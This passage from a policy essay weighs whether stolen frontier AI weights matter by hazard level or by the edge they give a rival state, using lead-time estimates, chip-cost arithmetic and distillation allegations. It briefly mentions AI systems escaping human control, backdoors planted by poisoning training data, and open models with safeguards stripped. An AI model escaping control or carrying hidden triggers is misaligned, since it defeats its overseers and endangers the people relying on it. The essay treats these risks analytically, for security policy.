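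For model theft, foreign availability concerns *B*. If an open-weight model matches the stolen one in the abilities that matter, then *B* = *C* and the thief gains nothing in capability. An open-weight model with a similar average score may still be much worse at finding software flaws, and a state that steals the closed model would then gain something important. Online access to a closed model does not make it equally available, because customers do not get its weights.

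The principle is a weaker argument for tolerating theft than for lifting export controls. A company that refuses an export loses the sale, perhaps to a foreign competitor, so a pointless restriction costs it money. Preventing theft loses no sales, but security also costs money, and a company has less reason to spend it on guarding a model when an equal one exists elsewhere.

Export control specialists also recognised that denying technology to rivals could not preserve a lead indefinitely. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, the 1987 study behind the newspaper's figures, recommended that the United States work with its allies to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. But it also held that the West's lead depended on continued progress, which required scientists to exchange technical information freely. Security measures that slow a developer's own research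 could therefore reduce the national lead they are meant to protect.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

The relative test requires deciding how large an advantage must be before it matters. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" for some technologies, under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said that this approach no longer suited the strategic environment, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

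The two policies set different thresholds for when a theft matters. Suppose a country is on the seventh generation of some technology and its rival, on the second, steals the fourth. The lead falls from five generations to three. That is tolerable if the country's policy is to stay two generations ahead, but if its policy is to keep the largest possible lead, even a smaller loss would matter.

The old approach, which Sullivan described as maintaining "relative" advantages, and the new one are both relative in the sense used here, because each measures success by the distance to a competitor. The new approach differs in that it no longer treats any particular lead as large enough.

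Sullivan was discussing export controls on chips, but in the same speech he listed AI among the technologies of particular importance and called for protection against intellectual property theft, so it is reasonable to ask what his principle would mean for weights. However, a rival with the designs for advanced chips still needs specialised factories and suppliers to produce them, whereas a stolen model is ready to use, though newer models soon overtake it. The largest possible lead in models might therefore be expensive to defend and short-lived. The principle also does not specify how much a government should pay for each additional month of lead. A developer that took it literally would have to give its highest level of security to every model even slightly better than a rival's.

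### What a state can do with a model that helps no terrorist

Suppose a developer successfully filters dangerous biology and cyberattack methods out of a frontier model's training data. The model falls below every hazard threshold but is excellent at engineering, planning and ordinary programming. A terrorist group that stole it would gain little, but a rival state could use it to design chips, organise military supplies, sort intercepted messages and run AI experiments.

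The state gains more because it already has the factories, soldiers, intelligence archives and laboratories that make such help valuable. Suppose the model makes technical staff 20% more productive. A group of ten people gains the equivalent of two more workers, while a state with 50,000 engineers gains 10,000. An absolute test measures help with particular harmful tasks, so it would miss this gain.

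In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) separates several ways in which very advanced AI could affect security. Mitre, a vice president at RAND, gave personal views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The last column gives the answers suggested by the definitions of the two tests, since Mitre did not discuss which test should apply to a stolen model.

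| Problem | Example | Test most relevant to a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to strike back | Both |
| Systemic shifts in power | A change in whether armed forces can hide from an enemy | Relative |
| Empowered nonexperts | Step-by-step help with destructive malware | Absolute |
| Artificial entities | An AI system that escapes human control | Absolute |
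| Instability | A pre-emptive attack caused by misjudging a rival's AI | Neither |

Systemic shifts are the clearest case for the relative test, because no single use of the model has to be catastrophic. An army might become slightly better at finding targets, coordinating its units, and choosing between many cheap weapons and a few precise ones. Together these improvements could change which side would win a war.

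Mitre adds, however, that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. A rival that cannot fit AI into its armed forces may therefore gain little from stolen weights. But one that adopts technology well and lacks good models could gain a great deal, perhaps more than the victim has gained from its own model.

Wonder weapons are different because equality between rivals may not be safe. If a model can disable an enemy's defences in a single attack, a theft that brings two rivals level gives both a reason to strike first. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes a related criticism of using a repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain international cooperation. The prospect of future rounds encourages cooperation only if both players will still be there, so the repeated game no longer applies when one can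 eliminate the other.

AI research may be the most important use of a stolen model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that China would gain most from models that American companies use internally but have not released. Some of these could generate training data or automate parts of AI development. A thief could also use a large stolen model to train smaller ones that need less computing power to run, which would partly offset US restrictions on chip sales. The article cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has already used its own R1 model to train smaller ones. It does not show how much a stolen model would speed up Chinese research, so that benefit is a forecast.

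If the forecast is right, the lead-time formula understates the damage, because it assumes that the thief's own progress continues at the same rate *g*, whereas a model that speeds up research would also increase *g*. The thief could then keep some of its advantage after the stolen weights had become outdated. Toner reported that leading companies increasingly use their own models, sometimes unreleased ones, to automate their work, and that many researchers think this could lead to a runaway cycle of improvement. But she warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests solely on theft, because Chinese AI scientists and engineers are innovative. A theft saves them less time if they can already make rapid progress without stolen models.

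### A test with no natural floor

A frontier model is better than what most states have, so almost any theft of one passes a test that requires only that *C* be greater than *B*. Even a slight improvement at writing advertisements would be enough. Such a test therefore doesn't help a developer choose which models to protect.

A usable version of this test needs a minimum gain, a minimum lead time and a list of the abilities that count. The Bucy panel suggested some questions that help with the list, such as whether an item has significant military utility in itself, whether it provides a critical manufacturing capability and whether the technology is changing quickly. But the panel never said how many months or years made lead time "meaningful". The list also tends to grow, because almost anything that strengthens an economy can eventually help pay for an army.

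A hazard threshold can be based on expected deaths or financial damage, but no similar fact explains why a six-month lead should count and a five-month lead should not. This objection seriously weakens the case for a policy of keeping the largest possible lead. It is less of a problem for a government that states its minimums openly and accepts that they are somewhat arbitrary.

### Whether the test feeds a race

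In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the belief that a state should hurry to build AGI before its rivals. They represent it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, because haste increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war and loss of control over AI. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because it might not bring a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else). With these numbers, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races (1 instead of 0). What each state expects its rival to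 do therefore becomes crucial, and a state that starts racing may convince its rival to do the same. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the conclusion is no stronger than the arguments for changing them.

One of those arguments is that a decisive advantage may depend on the size of the gap between two states rather than on reaching a particular level of AI capability. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival could then avoid domination by stealing the leader's weights, even without overtaking the leader. That theft would be a serious loss for a government counting on a large lead. Such a lead is also unreliable if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, leading AI companies are unlikely to be secure against top state hackers soon.

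Guarding a model differs from racing because strong security slows a rival and, as RAND's experts expected, often slows the developer too. But a government that treats every small loss of lead as a strategic defeat may alarm its rivals, and Mitre warns that perceptions of AI could matter as much as the technology. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers the possibility that the period before anyone knows who has AGI is especially dangerous. Secrecy also makes it harder for governments and the public to learn what frontier models can do, which they need to know. Toner argued that companies should not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information about risks.

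The race objection is therefore strongest when a government uses the relative test to justify building faster, and weaker when a developer uses it to decide which weights to secure.

### Who counts as the rival

The result of the relative test can change after an election or a treaty, even if the model and the thief stay the same. A Chinese company and an American company would also name different rivals when applying it. This is unavoidable in a test of advantage between states, but it is awkward for a private developer, which has no authority to decide which states are its country's rivals and may have customers in both countries.

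A developer also has to choose its security before it knows who will attack. This is less of a problem for a well-defended model, because only a few states have the skill to steal it, and the developer can plan around the one that would gain most. A criminal group could steal a weakly defended model simply to sell it, in which case the relevant baseline is the most likely buyer's rather than the thief's.

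## How large would the edge be, and how long would it last?

American developers and officials worry most about theft by China, so for them the relative test depends largely on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Outsiders cannot test models that Chinese developers keep private, so most estimates compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with the best closed models.

### How far behind open and Chinese models are

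The usual method is to take an open-weight model's test score and work out how long ago a closed model reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own evaluations. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that models can finish, using data from the evaluator METR.

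Tarun Chhabra and Sasha Baker, who head national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, also gave estimates but didn't explain how they reached them. They were speaking on a Stanford podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, soon after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3.

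| Source | Date | What it compares with the closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, general ability | 177 days |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight models, task length | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
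| Chhabra | Mid-2026 | Chinese models | 6–9 months, or about 18 without distillation |
| Baker | Mid-2026 | Chinese models | About 6 months |

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different abilities and different models. The gap can vary widely even within cybersecurity. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If those figures are right, stealing Mythos 5 would give a thief who already has access to GLM-5.3 almost no advantage in finding flaws, but could give them a large one in building exploits.

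The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. But the estimate for private tests may be too high, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

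It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber ability through most of 2025, and its later estimate was lower. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Chhabra and Baker both work for companies with an interest in the answer. A substantial lead makes their products look better, and if distillation is eroding that lead, their calls for government action against distillation are stronger. Chhabra also argued for keeping the export controls on chips. Still, both estimates of the present gap are close to AISI's and Barry's. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also put the gap at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

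Chhabra's figure of 18 months is much harder to check, because it describes a hypothetical world without distillation. Baker thought Chinese researchers would have produced very capable models anyway. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits Kimi K3 to Moonshot's skill at scaling up data, algorithms and architecture with far fewer resources than its American competitors. Distillation could still have saved Moonshot time, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

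All the figures in the table describe how long ago closed models were as good as their rivals are now. The lead time before those rivals reach the *current* frontier can be shorter, if they are improving faster. Mozilla's figures show the difference. Closed models could finish tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, a gap of 0.8 doublings. Task length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. The open models were therefore

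0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months behind,

but would need only

0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months to reach the level that closed models had already achieved.

A thief progressing at the same rate as the open models would save about three months by stealing the best closed model. This assumes that both trends continue. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, has an interest in showing that open models are catching up.

### What unreleased models change

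Suppose an American developer finishes a model *a* months before releasing it, and a Chinese equivalent appears *G* months after the American release. If the Chinese developer finished its model *b* months before releasing it, the lead between finished models is

*G* + *a* − *b*.

If the public gap is six months, and American companies hold their models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the real American lead is eight months. Unreleased models widen the gap only if American companies hold theirs back for longer than Chinese companies do, because equal delays cancel out.

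Claude Mythos Preview shows how a thief could benefit from the American delay. Five months after its announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models with similar abilities had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry's estimate also places GLM-5.3 close to the closed models of early 2026. A state that stole Mythos Preview at the time of its announcement would have had perhaps four or five months before anyone could download a comparable model. The lead would have been longer if the state had stolen the model earlier, while only Anthropic knew about it.

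The Chinese side has a delay as well. Willison reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot began selling access to the model before publishing its weights, which it promised to do by November 4. A comparison limited to downloadable models would have missed K3.1 Pro during that time, though Moonshot could already use it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very strong models in private. An American developer knows its own *a* but can only guess at *b*, so it may overestimate what a Chinese thief would gain.

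### What it costs to run a stolen model

A thief also needs chips to run the model. Ord (2025) argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights could become less valuable as models rely more on inference, the computing done each time a model is used. More inference lets a model reason for longer before it answers. As a rule of thumb, Ord estimated that 10 times as much inference improves performance about as much as 5 times as much training, and 100 times as much inference about as much as 25 times as much training. The weights store only the results of training, so a thief would have to supply the chips for inference.

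Ord imagined that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while inference grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling by a factor of four each year. A saving of $100 million would shrink to $25 million after a year and about $6 million after two. A thief who wanted to use the model as widely as leading companies use theirs would spend far more running it than the theft had saved on training.

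Ord offered this as one scenario. In another, developers use heavy inference during training to produce better training data for the next model. That model's weights then contain some of the benefit, and a thief gets it too. Training has also continued to improve since Ord wrote, as Kimi K3 shows, so the value of stolen weights has not stayed at the GPT-4 level.

Evidence from 2026 supports Ord's view that inference matters. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on cyber tasks. The model could handle tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens to work with, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million.

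But ten million tokens would cost at most $100 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million output tokens. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on Firefox with about $1,000 of computing power by studying security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. An intelligence service could afford to do that many times over.

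Ord's argument is much stronger for mass use. Chhabra compared a stolen model to a recipe that still requires a kitchen, and said that Chinese companies were already struggling to meet demand for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, puts the American share of high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%. China's share is a serious disadvantage in a global market but ample for espionage.

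### A worked example with 10,000 chips

Suppose a state steals a frontier model and sets aside a fixed stock of chips for it. The first three assumptions below are illustrative.

- The state has 10,000 advanced AI chips available.
- Each chip produces 500 tokens a second, counting all the requests it handles at once.
- The chips do useful work half the time.
- A million tokens are worth $10, the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro's output.

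The chips would then produce

10,000 × 500 × 0.5 × 86,400 = 216 billion tokens a day,

worth about $2.2 million. At the assumed price, a $1,000 exploit uses 100 million tokens. For comparison with public use, SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that one host of open models handles over 40 trillion tokens a day.

| Use of all 10,000 chips | Tokens required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits | 100 million each | 2,160 a day |
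| Long tasks for 50,000 engineers | 10 million each | One per engineer every 2.3 days |
| Matching one large public host | 40 trillion a day | About 0.5% of the volume |

Hackers would run out of suitable targets long before they ran out of chips, and even 100 chips could produce about 21 exploits a day. The engineers would get some help, but probably fewer long tasks than they would want. The state could not serve the public on a large scale, although comparing its output with the host's total is somewhat unfair if that total includes the text users send in, which takes less computing power to process. If the stolen model needed ten times as much computing power per token, the state could still build 216 exploits a day, but each engineer would wait more than three weeks for a long task.

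Running a stolen model also uses chips that could do other work. In a six-hour test, again by Z.ai's figures, Mythos 5 completed 247 attack-building tasks, 1.9 times as many as the 130 that GLM-5.3 completed. If a stolen copy of Mythos 5 took more than 1.9 times as many chips to run as GLM-5.3, a thief with a fixed stock of chips and plenty of similar tasks would complete more of them with GLM-5.3. Stealing Mythos 5 would then be worthwhile only for attacks that GLM-5.3 cannot build.

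### How a stolen lead shrinks

The thief's advantage starts at *C* − *B* and, if its baseline rises by *g* a year, falls steadily to zero over the lead time. If the model's value at any moment is proportional to its remaining advantage, the total value is the area of a triangle,

(*C* − *B*)² / 2*g*.

Halving the initial gap therefore reduces the total value to a quarter, because the advantage is half as large and lasts half as long. At the same rate of progress, stealing a model that is three months ahead is worth a quarter as much as stealing one that is six months ahead. A thief who needs two months to get a stolen model running loses more than half the value of a six-month lead, because the advantage is greatest at the start.

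The victim also keeps improving its models. The Decoder reports tests of cyber ability in which the length of task that the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. After a year at that rate, the newest models would handle tasks more than four times as long as a stolen model could. Defenders might also use newer models to find and fix the software flaws that the stolen one could exploit. Fasano and colleagues report that partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A thief could no longer use those that the affected companies had patched.

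The triangle underestimates the value of a theft if the thief uses a brief lead to gain something lasting. Someone who breaks into a power company's network in the second month may still have access two years later. Stolen documents and military plans may also stay useful that long. For such uses, a four-month lead at the right time could be worth more than a one-year lead in ordinary office work.

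### When a theft speeds up the thief

How much a stolen model speeds up the thief's own AI development depends on how the thief uses it.

Suppose the thief's researchers work faster with the stolen model, so that their rate of progress rises from *g* to (1 + *s*)*g*. They keep this advantage until their own models match the stolen one, and then return to their normal pace. They reach that level after *L* / (1 + *s*) years instead of *L*, a permanent saving of

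*L* × *s* / (1 + *s*).

If the lead time is six months and the stolen model makes research 20% faster, the thief saves one month. If it doubles the pace, the thief saves three months. On these assumptions the saving can't exceed six months, and would approach that only if the stolen model made research many times faster. A larger gain would require a runaway cycle of improvement.

The thief might also continue training the stolen weights directly. It would then start from *C* and could keep the full lead if it had the chips and know-how to improve the model further. This would probably be harder if the developer had used methods the thief did not understand.

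A third use is to train a model's successor on its outputs. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a system the AI company DeepMind built to learn the board game Go. It began with a model that suggested promising moves. A search program called that model thousands of times to look further ahead, which produced better moves than the model could choose alone. The developers then trained the model to predict those better moves directly, and repeated the process. Ord suggests that language models could improve similarly, by using a lot of inference compute to produce good answers and then learning from them.

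A thief could use the same method, although Ord was not writing about theft. A company that distils a closed model has to pay for access, and the developer can close the company's accounts or hide the model's reasoning. A thief with the weights can generate as many answers as its chips allow and read all the reasoning the model writes. The benefit lasts after the stolen model is obsolete, because the thief's later models have already learned from it. However, Chhabra said that distillation does not bring a company all the way to the frontier, and a copy of today's best model cannot provide examples of abilities it lacks.

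### Whether China wants American weights

A rival might decide that stealing a model is not worth the effort. In April 2026 Lohn told the US congressional commission that China's incentives to steal AI were mixed. He said American companies are competing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible. Its companies offer free models that are cheaper to develop and good enough for many purposes. Gaining a few months in capability may matter less for that strategy than keeping prices low.

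China has also been wary of American technology. It blocks American AI services, and as of April it had bought none of the chips that looser US export rules allowed. Lohn suggested the government may fear losing access to foreign technology in a crisis. It may also fear that an American model carries its developer's political views or a hidden trigger. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant such a trigger. Code that leaked from Anthropic contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product.

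Some of these concerns apply less to theft than to trade, since nobody can cut off a stolen copy. A hidden trigger would remain in the weights, but an intelligence service could isolate the model and check its work. Lohn also thought China's reasons to steal were growing. Besides giving China a model with tactical uses in hacking, theft could strengthen Chinese industry and weaken American companies' markets and influence.

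The distillation campaigns are the best evidence that Chinese companies will break rules to get American capabilities. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported an attack using 100,000 queries to Gemini.

On September 8 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory accusing six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a detailed account. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot alone used 18 American models. The table gives the agencies' main allegations.

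| Company | American models it used | Abilities it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service, agent tasks |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Reasoning, reinforcement learning data |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Coding, agent tasks |
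| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

To avoid detection, the companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as transfer stations, spread requests over many accounts and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, saying it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

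A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them. Their findings are therefore much better evidence of what the six companies want than of what Chinese intelligence services would steal.

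However, the Chinese state does benefit from the companies' work. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Chinese security agencies have adopted models from DeepSeek and other developers for military modernisation and mass surveillance. A military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on a system that uses DeepSeek. So the state has uses for better models, but it already gets useful ones from its own industry.

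Distillation is also a substitute for theft. A company that can buy a closed model's answers cheaply has less reason to take part in a difficult break-in, so widespread distillation does not prove that demand for weights is equally strong. That demand could grow if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. By Chhabra's figures, a rival would gain six to nine months by stealing a frontier model if it distils, and about 18 months if it cannot.

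## Where do the two tests give different answers?

A rival that trails by several months would gain something from stealing almost any new frontier model, but only some of those models are dangerous. Stealing a dangerous model gives no advantage to a rival that has already built or downloaded an equally capable one. The table shows a hypothetical theft for each combination of test results, assuming that Claude Mythos Preview is above a hazard threshold for cyberattacks.

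| | Gives a rival state an edge | Gives no rival state an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Above a hazard threshold | A Chinese agency steals Mythos Preview in April 2026, when no known Chinese model can match it at hacking | The agency steals Mythos Preview in December 2026, when anyone can download GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities |
| Below every hazard threshold | The agency steals a model that speeds up chip design but has learned almost nothing about weapons or hacking | The agency steals an old customer-service model that is weaker than free ones |

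The two tests give different answers for Mythos Preview in December and for the chip-design model. Under both tests, Mythos Preview needs strong protection in April and the customer-service model never does.

### When the rival already has an equal

In December, Mythos Preview is as good at breaking into a given network as it was in April, so stealing it still meets the absolute test. But the Chinese agency could use GLM-5.3 instead, so the theft hardly matters under the relative test.

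That conclusion is sound only if the two models are interchangeable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar argument made by some AI companies: that they can relax their safeguards without adding much risk if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. For deliberate misuse, this would require attackers to know about the competitor's model, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubted that the first two conditions would always hold, and thought the third unlikely because models have different strengths.

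A Chinese intelligence service would know about GLM-5.3 and could easily run it, but it might still benefit from stealing Mythos Preview. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is about as good as Anthropic's later Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but much worse at turning them into attacks. If Mythos Preview has a similar advantage in building attacks, the service could search for flaws with GLM-5.3 and exploit them with Mythos Preview. A rival therefore has an equal to the stolen model only if the models it can already use are as good in each ability that matters.

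Loss of control is another possible exception. Williams and colleagues note that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the probability. A state that ran a stolen model alongside its own would add to this danger even if it gained no advantage, though it might not if it replaced its own model with the stolen one.

### When the model gives an edge but no dangerous ability

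Weapons manufacturing could offer the same kind of edge as chip design. On the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said that frontier models might help the United States close its deficit in defence manufacturing, and perhaps overtake China, if it stays at the frontier. He said the models already showed promise in supporting robotics. If he is right, a theft that gave Chinese factories the same help could deprive the United States of an important military advantage without bringing any terrorist closer to a weapon. However, Anthropic sells such models, and Chhabra did not quantify how much they help.

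The absolute test would miss that loss. It also doesn't account for what the thief might build with the model. A model that is below every hazard threshold but good at AI research could help a rival produce a dangerous model sooner.

### When the thief is a criminal group

Suppose a ransomware gang, rather than a Chinese agency, had stolen Mythos Preview in April. The theft would have met the absolute test, because the gang could have attacked hospitals and power companies whose software still had the flaws that Anthropic was trying to get fixed. It would have met the relative test only if the gang had sold or given a copy to a rival state, since otherwise no rival state would have gained anything.

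This gap is serious because criminals break into AI companies, as in the Fireworks AI breach, and a developer is more likely to stop them than to stop a state.

A government could extend the relative test to count an advantage for any hostile group. The gang probably has no model of its own, so its baseline is the best open-weight model, and its gain in April would have been large. However, the extended test would also count a model that only improved the gang's bookkeeping, and a gang's gain affects national security only if the gang can do serious harm with it. The test would therefore need a hazard threshold, which would make it a version of the absolute test for criminals.

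### Four thefts on a timeline

The answer also depends on when the theft happens and how old the stolen model is. A simple timeline shows how, under these assumptions:

- The leading country's newest model crosses the hazard threshold, *H*, at month 0.
- Both countries improve at the same steady pace, and the rival is always six months behind. Its own newest model therefore crosses *H* at month 6.
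- A single number measures capability, and there is only one threshold.
- The thief can use a stolen model immediately, and the model does not speed up the thief's research.
- Nobody publishes a comparable open-weight model.
- A theft meets the relative test if it saves the rival at least three months.

If the leader finished a model at month *m*, the rival would match it at month *m* + 6 without any theft. Stealing it at month *t* therefore gives the rival a lead time of

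*m* + 6 − *t* months,

or nothing if the result is negative. If the stolen model is above *H*, the rival gets a dangerous model 6 − *t* months early, or no earlier if *t* is 6 or more.

| Month of theft | Model stolen | Lead time gained | When the rival gets a dangerous model | Absolute test | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | The newest | 6 months | No earlier | Not met | Met |
| 2 | The one finished at month 0 | 4 months | 4 months early | Met | Met |
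| 8 | The one finished at month 0 | None | No earlier | Met | Not met |
| 8 | The newest | 6 months | No earlier | Met | Met |

Only the theft at month 2 brings the danger forward. The four extra months could matter a great deal if defenders would have used them to patch their systems or prepare treatments.

By month 8 the rival has had a dangerous model of its own for two months. Stealing the month-0 model gives it nothing, yet the theft meets the absolute test as clearly as it did at month 2. Stealing the newest model advances the rival by six months, which may be valuable, but it creates no new kind of danger because it only improves the rival's existing ability to do what *H* describes.

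Neither test singles out the theft at month 2. The condition that does is

*B* < *H* ≤ *C*,

which means that the stolen model is above the threshold and the thief's best alternative is below it. Checking this requires the evidence for both tests, since someone has to measure the stolen model and also estimate what the rival has.

These results depend on the assumptions. Suppose there is a second, higher threshold, such as helping experts create new biological weapons, and the leader crosses it at month 7. The rival would reach it on its own at month 13, so stealing the newest model at month 8 would bring the new danger forward by five months. If the thief needs two months to get a stolen model running, the theft at month 2 brings the original danger forward by only two months.

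The theft at month −1 is more worrying if the stolen model speeds up research. If it made the rival's researchers 20% faster, the rival would cross *H* at month 5, one month earlier than without the theft. If the rival could continue training the stolen weights and improve them as fast as the leader does, it would cross *H* at month 0, six months earlier. In both cases, the theft would bring the danger forward even though the stolen model was below the threshold.

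### When the gap holds but the danger grows

The danger from a rival can grow while the gap stays the same. On the timeline, the rival is six months behind at both month 5 and month 7, but between those dates it gets a model above *H*, which a government watching only the gap would miss.

In mid-2026, Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months. He told the Freeman Spogli Institute that even if that gap holds, the capability Chinese companies gain through distillation becomes a concern "once you hit certain thresholds of absolute capability". His argument is at least as strong for stolen weights, because a thief gets the whole model. He also thought the lead itself mattered, saying in the same conversation that six to nine months of superior cyber capability was important for national security.

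OpenAI's Sasha Baker added that companies often distil a model's abilities without copying its safeguards, and that many Chinese models therefore allow tasks that American companies work hard to prevent. Distillation could then spread a hazard without narrowing the lead. Both speakers have a commercial interest in action against distillation, but that interest does not affect the logic of Chhabra's argument.

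The Chinese government could also come to use the absolute test. Chhabra expected it to become concerned at some point about the capabilities that Chinese companies release, partly for its own security. If it then limited what they could publish, it would be judging its own country's models by the hazard they pose, regardless of who was ahead.

### Open-weight models and marginal risk

Open-weight models are the hardest case because publishing a dangerous model spreads the hazard to everyone and removes the advantage a thief could gain from an equally capable closed model. Guarding the closed model is therefore pointless under the relative test, but its theft still matters under the absolute test because the model is still dangerous. Yet it seems wasteful to pay for protection against state hackers when anyone can download an equivalent.

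Attackers do not have to remove an open model's safeguards themselves. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face offers thousands of versions of advanced open models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed.

People debating open models often ask how much risk a model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. The paper proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk and applies them to the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities.

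| Step | What to establish | Their answer for finding vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Hackers, small groups or states could automate the search |
| Existing risk | What attackers can do without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools |
| Existing defences | What protects people now | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders' own searches |
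| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known malicious success with an open model |
| Ease of defence | How defenders could respond | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty | What could overturn the answer | Attackers might get better tools than defenders, or defenders might not invest |

Kapoor and colleagues judged this marginal risk to be low. But they found a considerable marginal risk from open models that create sexual images of real people without consent, because these models made such images much easier to produce and defences were weak. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies had not shown an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

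The cyber result is now out of date because Ament and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build a working attack on Firefox, a more dangerous ability than finding flaws. The six steps are still useful because an analyst following them must state the attacker, the alternative and the defence before claiming that a model adds risk.

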